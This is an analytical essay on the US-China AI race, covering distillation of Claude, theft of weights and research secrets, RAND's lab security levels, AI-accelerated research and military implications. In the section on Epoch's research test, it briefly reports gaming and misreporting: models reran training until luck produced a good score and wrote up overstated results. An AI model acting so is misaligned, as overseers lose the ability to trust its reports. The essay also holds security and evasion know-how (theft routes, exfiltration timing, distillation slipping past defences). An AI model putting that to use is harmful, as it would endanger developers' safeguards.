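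A newer way to catch up is to use the leader's models as engineers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had Claude help build its training environments and research new model designs, and SenseTime had it write the software for distilling Claude. Defences against copying may not stop this, because a request to fix a training program looks like any other programming job. This help will become more valuable as the models get better at AI research.

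### Whether a copier can overtake

A model that learns only by imitating another is unlikely to get far beyond it. For this reason, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, took the unusual step in July 2026 of banning the company's AI division from distilling any models but its own. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in the Chinese AI newsletter AI Under Heaven, he told staff that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap with the leader, and would make the leader hard to surpass. Zhang admitted that giving up distillation of other companies' models was causing ByteDance to fall behind.

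ByteDance may have had a more self-interested motive. The Information reported that it wanted to avoid angering the White House, which has particular power over a company with so much business abroad. The ban was also a smaller change than it sounds, because ByteDance had forbidden the distillation of closed models since 2023.

In March 2026 the leading Chinese model on the voting website Arena was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, only 39 points behind the top American model. If ByteDance's staff obeyed that older policy, a Chinese company can get that close without copying closed American models. But Arena is a poor guide to skill at long programming tasks, where Chinese companies seem to have copied most. ByteDance is also much richer than the start-ups it competes with.

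Chinese laboratories have produced original work. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has complained that Chinese breakthroughs mostly make models more efficient rather than develop the underlying principles. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now.

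A company that copies now can still overtake the leader later. Distillation can bring its model close to the frontier, and its own reinforcement learning can then take the model further. If the Zyphra researcher is right that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, Chinese laboratories already have experience with the stage that matters most for overtaking. But they lack the compute to do it faster than American laboratories. They could pull ahead if the compute gap closed, if the Americans slowed down, or if a Chinese laboratory found a much better method and kept it secret. DeepSeek published its best ideas, so American laboratories, which have more chips, could use them too.

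If the United States stopped distillation, it would therefore probably widen its lead for a while, but it would also push other Chinese companies towards the independence that Zhang chose for ByteDance. Many would struggle to follow him. ByteDance's other businesses can support it while its models are second-rate, but a start-up that depends on its latest model may not survive a year without a competitive one.

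## Theft of model weights and research secrets

When American companies make distillation harder, rivals have more reason to steal the model itself. Anthropic made this point in an August 2026 risk report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A distiller spends months collecting a model's answers and training on them, and usually ends up with a weaker model. A thief who copies the weights gets the original and can run it immediately, without the safeguards its developer imposes on customers. The victim still has the weights, so it may not notice the theft. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight.

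The thief also needs to succeed at only one company. If three American companies have frontier models, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its weights safe for a year, the chance that all three do so is only about 73 percent.

### A finished model or the methods behind it

Spies could steal a laboratory's model weights, its algorithmic secrets, or both. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a secret helps the thief build better models of its own. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this method before it was published would have gained no new model to run, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

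Stolen weights start to go out of date immediately. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a stolen model would be about 7 points behind after six months. A single theft could therefore close roughly the whole gap at first, but the benefit would last only about as long as the original lead. If Chinese laboratories trail by seven months and keep up their pace, their own models would match the stolen one about seven months after the theft.

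The value of stolen secrets depends on how many of them the rival lacks. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year and better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.8, stealing a full year's worth of methods that the rival lacked would save it ln(2.8) / ln(13) = 0.4 years, or about five months. At the same growth rate, the tenfold to hundredfold advantage that Aschenbrenner expected from American secrets would be worth 11 to 22 months, more than the entire lead that Epoch AI and others observe.

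Research secrets keep their value from one model to the next, but only until the rival would have discovered them anyway or something better replaces them. A training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. China has all three, so at present the secrets are probably worth more to it than any one set of weights. The weights would be worth more to North Korea, though it could sell a stolen method to a country able to use it.

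Faster progress changes this comparison. If AI-run research packed seven months of progress into one, an ordinary stolen model would be obsolete in about a month, and so would many stolen methods. But a model that can do AI research can also find new methods. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that if China stole an automated researcher, it could start its own cycle of recursive self-improvement, and might even overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. At that stage the weights would matter more than any particular secret, because the thief could use them to work out many of the secrets. (Weights also reveal some of the methods that went into them.)

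All of this assumes a single theft. But spies who remain inside a company's network can copy each new model as it appears, and the most capable intruders typically go undetected for years. With that access, a rival's lag would stay close to zero however fast the leader moved.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of AI lab security uses a framework from RAND (2024), which lists 38 ways of obtaining model weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover of the building. RAND asked experts how well five classes of attacker could carry out each one. For attacks that exploit flaws in the software that runs AI models, it estimated that an amateur's chance of success was below 20 percent and that the most capable states' chance was above 80 percent.

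RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard security products, limits on access |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on guarded servers, records of all access, outside reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
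| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

In RAND's scheme, the same country can be the attacker at both level 4 and level 5, depending on how badly it wants the weights. A leading cyber power can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind that level 4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires level 5. A laboratory at level 4 might therefore hold off Chinese spies for years, then fail once Beijing made stealing the laboratory's weights a national priority. Beijing would have good reason to do so if it thought the laboratory was about to build superintelligence.

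At Level 5, a laboratory would keep its model's weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is serving customers. Nobody would enter the room where the weights are stored without supervision, and even people with permission to work on them couldn't carry much data out. The laboratory would develop its own software and hardware or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers, and it would let its service fail rather than compromise security.

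RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Some of the experts it consulted thought level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

Defenders have one advantage in the size of a frontier model's weights. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A gigabit-per-second connection could send them in about six hours. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, the transfer would take about a month, giving defenders time to notice. Anthropic is among the companies that limit outgoing traffic. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits can be tight enough to stop a thief without disrupting legitimate use.

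Research secrets lack the protection that large file sizes give model weights, because many are small enough to remember. Participants in a RAND workshop said that the idea for the transformer, the design most current language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They rated many ways of getting secrets through people as highly feasible, even for the weakest attackers. The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which limits each employee's knowledge to what their job requires.

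### Where the laboratories stand

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, also said that neither fully reached level 3.

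Anthropic's own security standard, ASL-3, is separate from RAND's scale and covers criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through flaws nobody else has discovered. Anthropic's August report acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could reliably stop those attackers. Because RAND's third level does include insiders, a rating slightly below it is plausible.

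There is less public evidence about OpenAI, mainly Rosen's judgement and the two anonymous sources. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Security has improved since 2024, when Aschenbrenner thought China could infiltrate American laboratories very easily. That year, RAND recommended that companies keep all copies of their weights on a few closely watched systems and let fewer people use them. It found that few companies had taken these steps, though all could do so within a year. In *Security*, a later talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, which would fail even level 2.

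Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April 2026. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. RAND had recommended much the same measures two years earlier.

Attackers have improved as well. Anthropic began the effort because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly from adding computing infrastructure quickly and running many AI agents of its own. RAND's estimates also date from before AI models could find serious software flaws on their own. A criminal gang with a good hacking model may now be able to do what only an intelligence service could do in 2024, so a laboratory that met level 3 then could fall below it without changing anything. Defenders can use the same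 models to find flaws in their own systems first, as Anthropic does, but they have to fix all the important ones.

### Thefts, leaks and insiders

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. The known leaks are less dramatic. One of Meta's language models appeared online in 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of another strong model in January 2024.

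In April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic used a software flaw to gain access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. rud.is reports that they could use the model but never reached its weights, and that Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out. The case still shows that a laboratory has to trust many outsiders.

In the best-known insider case, the US Justice Department indicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in March 2024, accusing him of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. One of the companies, a start-up, had offered to make him its chief technology officer, according to OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). Google has invested in counter-espionage for years, so younger companies that are hiring quickly are probably easier targets.

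This short list is weak evidence that theft is rare, because national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about most of the top-level state operations they know of. Distillation is better evidence, because a company that already had Claude's weights would hardly have gone to such trouble to collect its answers. Alibaba and the other distillers therefore probably didn't have the weights. A Chinese intelligence service might have them and keep them to itself, since a sudden improvement in Chinese models would reveal the theft.

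### What a thief can do with a ninth of the compute

A rival that steals the leader's best model closes the capability gap, but it still has to run the model on its own chips. If the United States has nine times China's compute and both countries devote the same share to running the model, the United States will run nine copies for every Chinese one. Parrack thinks this would let the United States set several AI defenders against every AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

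The thief would also fall behind again in research. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of an equally capable rival does research about 1.9 times as fast. In the year after a theft, the thief would make as much progress as the leader made in a little over six months, and so end the year nearly six months behind. The leader would need about a year to rebuild most of its present lead, provided nothing else was stolen in that time.

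The nine-to-one ratio probably overstates the thief's disadvantage in running copies of a stolen model, because some chips that count for little in H100-equivalents, such as Nvidia's H20, have the fast memory needed to run them.

A thief can also concentrate its chips on one purpose. If China used all its compute for military research and hacking, the United States would have to devote about 11 percent of its own to match it. Getting that much would not be easy, because most American AI chips belong to companies with customers to serve, and the government would have to buy or commandeer the capacity.

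Having fewer copies matters least in tasks that need only a small number. A million copies can do far more factory planning or drug research than 100,000, but if 1,000 copies can find a way into a country's power grid within a week, another 99,000 add little. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first few superintelligences might be able to shut down an older military by hacking alone. Parrack's extra defenders would help only if they found the security flaws first and the owners fixed them in time, and hospitals and power stations can't always replace their software quickly. For biological weapons, too, the number of copies may matter less than laboratories and materials.

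A thief could use some stolen knowledge without running many copies of an AI model. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. Foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If they stole a mathematical shortcut for breaking the encryption, they might need only a fairly ordinary computer to use it, in which case an American advantage in AI chips would not protect the messages.

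So after a theft, a large compute advantage would do a lot to preserve American economic strength and research speed, but much less to protect against the most dangerous uses of the stolen model.

### What security costs

Anthropic's work in 2026 gives some idea of how much effort better security takes. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused work on most new features. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If the lead is seven months, a six-week delay is worth accepting when it cuts the chance of losing the whole lead to theft by about 20 percentage points. The national lead would shrink by less than six weeks because other American companies would carry on. But Anthropic bears the burden alone while the whole country shares the benefit, so companies will tend to do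 too little about security.

Protecting secrets from states would burden a lab more than protecting weights. Most researchers can do their jobs without copying the weights, but not without knowing the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two security levels to require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Compartmentalisation also slows research, because a team that doesn't know what another team has tried may repeat its failed experiments.

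American laboratories depend heavily on researchers of Chinese origin, which makes vetting difficult. The Chinese government can put pressure on these researchers by threatening relatives at home, but spies can bribe or blackmail people of any origin. A researcher who loses a job in San Francisco can also legally take years of secrets to a laboratory in Beijing. Banning researchers of Chinese origin could therefore cause more leaks than it prevented. It makes more sense to vet everyone who handles the most sensitive work, and to keep that group small. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to weights to a few dozen people, though others thought this neither feasible nor necessary.

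Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a laboratory is safe. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its weights, but the public version leaves out the caveats on six of them and doesn't reveal which six. The omission denies attackers a list of weak points but also prevents anyone else from judging the controls. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wants independent evaluators to have access to AI companies' internal systems. Each evaluator would be another possible source of leaks, but a few vetted ones who worked on the company's premises and took no files away would add little risk.

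### Whether governments should help

Private companies can't easily defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service. The US government knows more about how such services operate, partly from classified sources, and can test a company's defences with similar methods. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach RAND's highest security level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the risks laboratories describe and what they spend on security. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it.

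Engineers have begun to work out what level 5 would look like in practice. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built sites that run finished models, with fixed software and one-way data links. Such a site could protect a model in use, but researchers who change their code every day couldn't work there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a detailed standard, tries to allow frequent updates and productive work.

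Government help has drawbacks. American intelligence agencies have suffered serious thefts themselves, so their involvement would not guarantee security. Officials who control a laboratory's security would gain influence over its research, and the public might struggle to see how they used that influence. If the government classified the research, many foreign-born scientists could no longer take part, and independent evaluators would need clearances. Taxpayers would also pay to protect some very valuable companies.

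These objections apply mostly to government control of research, and much less to sharing intelligence about attackers, testing defences or setting minimum standards for storing weights. Some of the work also has to start years in advance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need the top security levels to start planning their buildings, vetting programmes and supply chains now. A company that waited until it had an automated researcher would have to run it in buildings not designed to keep out a determined state.

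## Whether AI that does AI research would widen the lead

Researchers at AI laboratories improve their models by thinking of a change, writing the code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. As models take over more of this work, better models should arrive sooner, and they will do the work better than the last ones did. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, might turn a small head start into a large one.

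Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each new model helps and how much harder the next one is to make. Suppose each generation of models doubles the speed of research, but the next generation takes one and a half times as much research because the easy improvements have gone. Each generation then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next five take about 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3. At the start, a rival seven months behind trails by a little more than half a generation. When the leader finishes its sixth generation, a rival still seven months behind is only just finishing its fourth. (If each generation took three times as much research, the intervals would lengthen to 18 and then 27 months, and seven months would soon count for little.)

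A lead of a fixed number of months is therefore a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If progress tripled in speed, a seven-month lead would equal 21 months of progress at the old pace. On Epoch AI's index, that would raise the gap from about 8 points to nearly 25, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a few months might be decisive, since it could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

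### A simple model of research speed

The lead in months might also grow, depending on how fast each side does research. The estimate by Parrack that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the research speed is enough for a rough model. If speed rises with compute to the power b, then 3.5 to the power b equals 1.9, and

b = ln(1.9) / ln(3.5) = 0.51

Research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a laboratory needs about four times as many chips to go twice as fast. Speed rises more slowly than compute because research is hard to split up. Many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish, and separate teams often try the same thing.

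Suppose a Chinese laboratory reaches some level of capability seven months after an American one, and the American laboratory takes T months to get from that level to superintelligence. With 3.5 times less compute, the Chinese laboratory takes 1.9T months, so it reaches superintelligence 7 + 0.9T months after the American one. The table shows the final lead in months for this and other compute ratios.

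| Compute ratio | Speed ratio | Leader takes 6 more months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 1 | 1.4 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 | 12 | 18 | 29 |
| 9 to 1 | 3.1 | 19 | 32 | 57 |

If equally good models help both sides equally, this calculation depends only on how long the leader takes, not on how much AI speeds up research. A very fast loop therefore adds fewer months to the lead than a slow one, though each of those months is worth more.

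But the model doesn't fit the record since 2023. A speed ratio of 1.9 should have added well over a year to the American lead, yet the lead has stayed at around seven months. This is most likely because methods spread between the two sides, whereas the model assumes that each side has only what it discovers for itself. So far, reality has been closer to the assumption in the section on computing power that both sides have equally good algorithms, in which case a constant compute ratio gives a constant lead.

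Copying can be added to the estimate by measuring progress in months at the old pace. The leader advances by 1 each month, and the follower's own research advances it by 1 / 1.9 = 0.53. Without copying, the follower would fall another 0.47 behind each month, so a seven-month gap stays constant if copying closes about 7 percent of it each month. The next case assumes that AI triples the speed of research on both sides.

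- If copying still closes 7 percent of the gap a month, the gap grows until it is worth 21 months of the old progress. The leader covers that distance in seven months, so the lead in months hasn't changed.
- If AI makes copying three times as fast as well, the gap stays where it was and the lead falls to a little over two months.
- If copying stops, the gap grows by 1.4 months of old progress every month, without limit.

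The follower's models are also worse, so they may speed up its research less. If the follower's research only doubled in speed while the leader's tripled, and copying continued at 7 percent, the lead would settle at nearly ten months. All these figures are only as reliable as Parrack's 1.9, but they show that the lead depends on the speed of copying as well as the speed of research.

### How far the loop has gone

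Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own progress. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of how much of a company's research and development AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did not work without people in any area. About 30,000 copies were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

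Anthropic based the index on its own messages and documents, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that no standard method exists. The share of work Claude led is also a poor measure of how much it sped up research. If that 26 percent had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from people working faster with Claude's help.

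The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times what it was before.

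Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate depends heavily on the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

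Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had a reason to appear to be progressing quickly, but it also had a reason to appear safe. METR concluded that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

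Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Those using its best internal model thought, on average, that it made them 12 times as productive, though people are bad at judging their own productivity. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, because so much else limits it. Redwood reads an earlier statement by Anthropic as implying that they would have to work about 40 times as fast. If progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, 12-fold productivity would make progress 2.9 times as fast under Redwood's guess and 1.6 times as fast under its reading of Anthropic's statement. METR's estimate of about two times falls between them.

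Thomas Kwa of METR estimated productivity from code instead of self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this makes a researcher more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and concise as before. Some colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer. Under Redwood's conversion, doubling a researcher's output would speed up progress by only about a third.

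Epoch AI's test of whether models could do research on their own gave a much less impressive result. The test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), required two models to invent a training method that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model learns from its own past mistakes. Each model had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, with 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

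GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch accounted for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have copied older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

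One task isn't enough to establish how well AI does research, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. But the result is compatible with METR's. A laboratory can double its pace if its researchers choose the ideas and check the results while models do most of the work in between, and METR was told that Anthropic mostly works this way. AI is already helping to build better AI, but people are still essential to the process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) goes further, claiming that AI's ability to build AI has been the main cause of drastically faster progress since about the summer. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July stating that full automation was close.

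Forecasters have changed their minds quickly and could do so again. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Eleven months earlier, the group's model had given May 2031 as its central date for AI that could write software almost unaided, and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The new forecast relies mainly on an estimate of the speed-up at one laboratory, so it adds little independent evidence to METR's.

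### Whether a shortage of compute would stall the loop

AIs that do research need chips to run on, and so do their experiments. If their number grows much faster than the supply of chips, they will spend much of their time waiting for results. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI multiplies the research workforce by 1,000 and every member is as productive as the best human researchers. Progress speeds up only 25-fold in that case, but this would still fit a year's progress into about two weeks. AI research might therefore move very fast even with a severe shortage of chips.

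The Project also argues that if China had two to four times as much talent, this would matter little beside these numbers, but that doesn't follow. If each doubling of the workforce helped equally, four times the talent would make research 1.9 times as fast, the same speedup Parrack expects from 3.5 times the compute. Human talent would matter less once AI did most of the research, because the supply of researchers would then depend on chips.

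*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on compute and not on research labour, which rules out a loop that accelerates through better software alone. Because this is an assumption, made partly for simplicity, the model can't show that a shortage of chips would stop such a loop.

METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant one over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It was not confident in this finding because its view had changed several times as it learned more. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concluded in January 2026 that the evidence was insufficient to forecast automated research and that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR's access has improved the evidence for one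 company, but a 12-month outlook is too short to show where the loop of AI improving AI would end.

A shortage of compute would slow both countries but could still help the United States relative to China. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI does all the research and only compute limits the pace. A laboratory's chips would then determine both how many AI researchers it had and how many experiments they could run, so research speed would probably rise more steeply with compute than it does now. If the model's exponent on compute rose from about 0.5 to 0.7, a leader with 3.5 times its rival's compute would do research 2.4 times as fast as the rival, instead of 1.9 times.

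### What could close the gap

Technological leads have usually faded. *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives the examples of Britain's monopoly on machinery and American dominance in semiconductors, which were lost to imitation and diminishing returns. RAND contrasts this pattern with the view that advanced AI could let a leader make its lead permanent. Recursive self-improvement is one reason to expect AI to be different, but imitation and diminishing returns would still apply.

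Diminishing returns would shrink the capability gap but might not shorten the lead in time. Suppose progress becomes very hard just beyond the level of the best human researchers. The leader would get there first and slow down, and the follower would close most of the gap. But the follower would then face the same difficulty with fewer chips, so it could still reach each new level many months later. That delay would matter much less, because the two sides' models would be nearly equal in capability.

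Leaks threaten a lead based on better methods more than one based on compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances in one country soon spread to the other or get stolen, which leaves compute as the main source of the lead. Epoch AI similarly argues that if a trick helps everyone equally, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. So leaks can stop the lead from growing without putting the follower ahead.

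Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help others, since it told METR that it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping the best models inside the company also slows distillation. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and according to thezvi the acceleration is hard to see in the public models alone. If laboratories keep more of their progress to themselves, Chinese companies will have less to copy, unless spies can reach it.

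The leader loses a month of lead for every month it pauses, if the follower keeps working. On the table's figures, a leader with 3.5 times the compute and 12 months of work left could stop for six months and still finish a year ahead, but only if nothing leaks. With copying at 7 percent a month and research at the old pace, a six-month pause would cut a seven-month gap to about two months. Pauses aren't always voluntary. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Proposed limits on recursive self-improvement would slow it deliberately, and their effect on the lead would depend on whether China slowed down too.

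China could also narrow the gap by pooling its compute. American chips are split among many competing companies, so a single Chinese project might come close to the largest American laboratory even though China has far fewer chips in total. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that China had 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, and imagined it putting two thirds of that into one national project. That project would have 10 percent of the world's compute, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. With 1.5 to 2 times the compute, the American company would do research only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow slowly even if nothing leaked.

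More recent figures make pooling look less powerful. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, so pooling two thirds of it would give one project under 7 percent. An American company with 15 to 20 percent would have two to three times as much and would do research 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. China could match an American leader that had only 10 percent by pooling all its compute, but it would have to take chips from every business, ministry and military project that uses them. It would also have trouble including the chips its companies rent abroad, now that the United States restricts such rentals. And the pooled project would have to run on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei hardware.

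The United States could respond by pooling its chips. With a nine-to-one advantage in chips, a single American project would do research about three times as fast as a single Chinese one, compared with 1.9 times for one leading laboratory today. But there would then be no American competitors to carry on if that project paused or a training run failed.

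## From a technical lead to military and economic dominance

On the day a country reached superintelligence, it would have the same missiles, factories and soldiers as the day before. To turn its model into power over a rival, it would have to invent better weapons and machines, test them, mass-produce them, deploy them and learn to use them well.

### From a model to a weapon in service

These steps usually take many years. The United States chose the design of its F-35 fighter in 2001, flew the first one in 2006, had a squadron ready for combat in 2015 and approved full-rate production only in 2024. Urgent programmes go faster. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in about three years, and the F-117 stealth aircraft went from contract to operational squadron in five.

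The ranges below are rough estimates for a major weapon, and the steps overlap.

| Step | Usual time today | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Invention and design | 3 to 10 years | Most of the thinking, but not physical experiments |
| Testing | 2 to 8 years | Simulation and analysis, but not test flights |
| Manufacture in quantity | 3 to 10 years | Planning at first, and construction once robots can do it |
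| Deployment | 1 to 3 years | Training, if the weapon operates itself |
| Doctrine | 5 to 20 years | War games and planning, more than officers' habits |

Software can skip most of this. An intelligence agency can start using a new hacking tool, or a better program for reading satellite images, within days. So the earliest military gains from a better model would probably come in hacking and intelligence.

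Much of the delay in deploying hardware is unrelated to invention. President Trump ordered a national missile defence system, Golden Dome, in January 2025 and expected it to be fully operational before he left office in January 2029, according to 10News' *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' now estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* gives an expected completion date of 2035. In November 2026, Senate appropriators cut the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill, according to Lawrence (2026), *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. A superintelligence might design a much cheaper interceptor, but Congress would still have to fund it.

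Armies also have to trust a new weapon and learn how to fight with it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says a key obstacle to the American military adopting systems that contain AI is that they are hard to validate fully. In 1940 France and Britain had about as many tanks as Germany, but the Germans had worked out a better way to use them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, RAND, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI in ways that favour large numbers, deception, delegated command and resistance to hacking, which might mean changing important parts of how it traditionally operates.

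Slow steps between building a model and fielding weapons based on it delay the military lead but do not necessarily shrink it. Suppose Chinese laboratories match an American model after seven months, and each country then needs five years to turn the model's ideas into weapons. The American weapons enter service seven months earlier. But if Chinese factories and armed forces need only four years, the Chinese weapons enter service five months before the American ones.

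### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. According to Situational Awareness, a coalition of roughly equal size destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust.

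He thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years, which is roughly the one-to-three-year lead he thinks could be decisive. A seven-month lead would be worth about six years of progress. An army six years ahead of its enemy has a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the coalition had over Iraq.

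The coalition's soldiers also had their better equipment before the war and already knew how to use it. The F-117 had been in service for seven years when the war began. The coalition spent months building up its forces in Saudi Arabia without interference, then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground war. Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that advanced technology produced such lopsided losses only because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. China would be unlikely to give an attacker so much time or fight so poorly.

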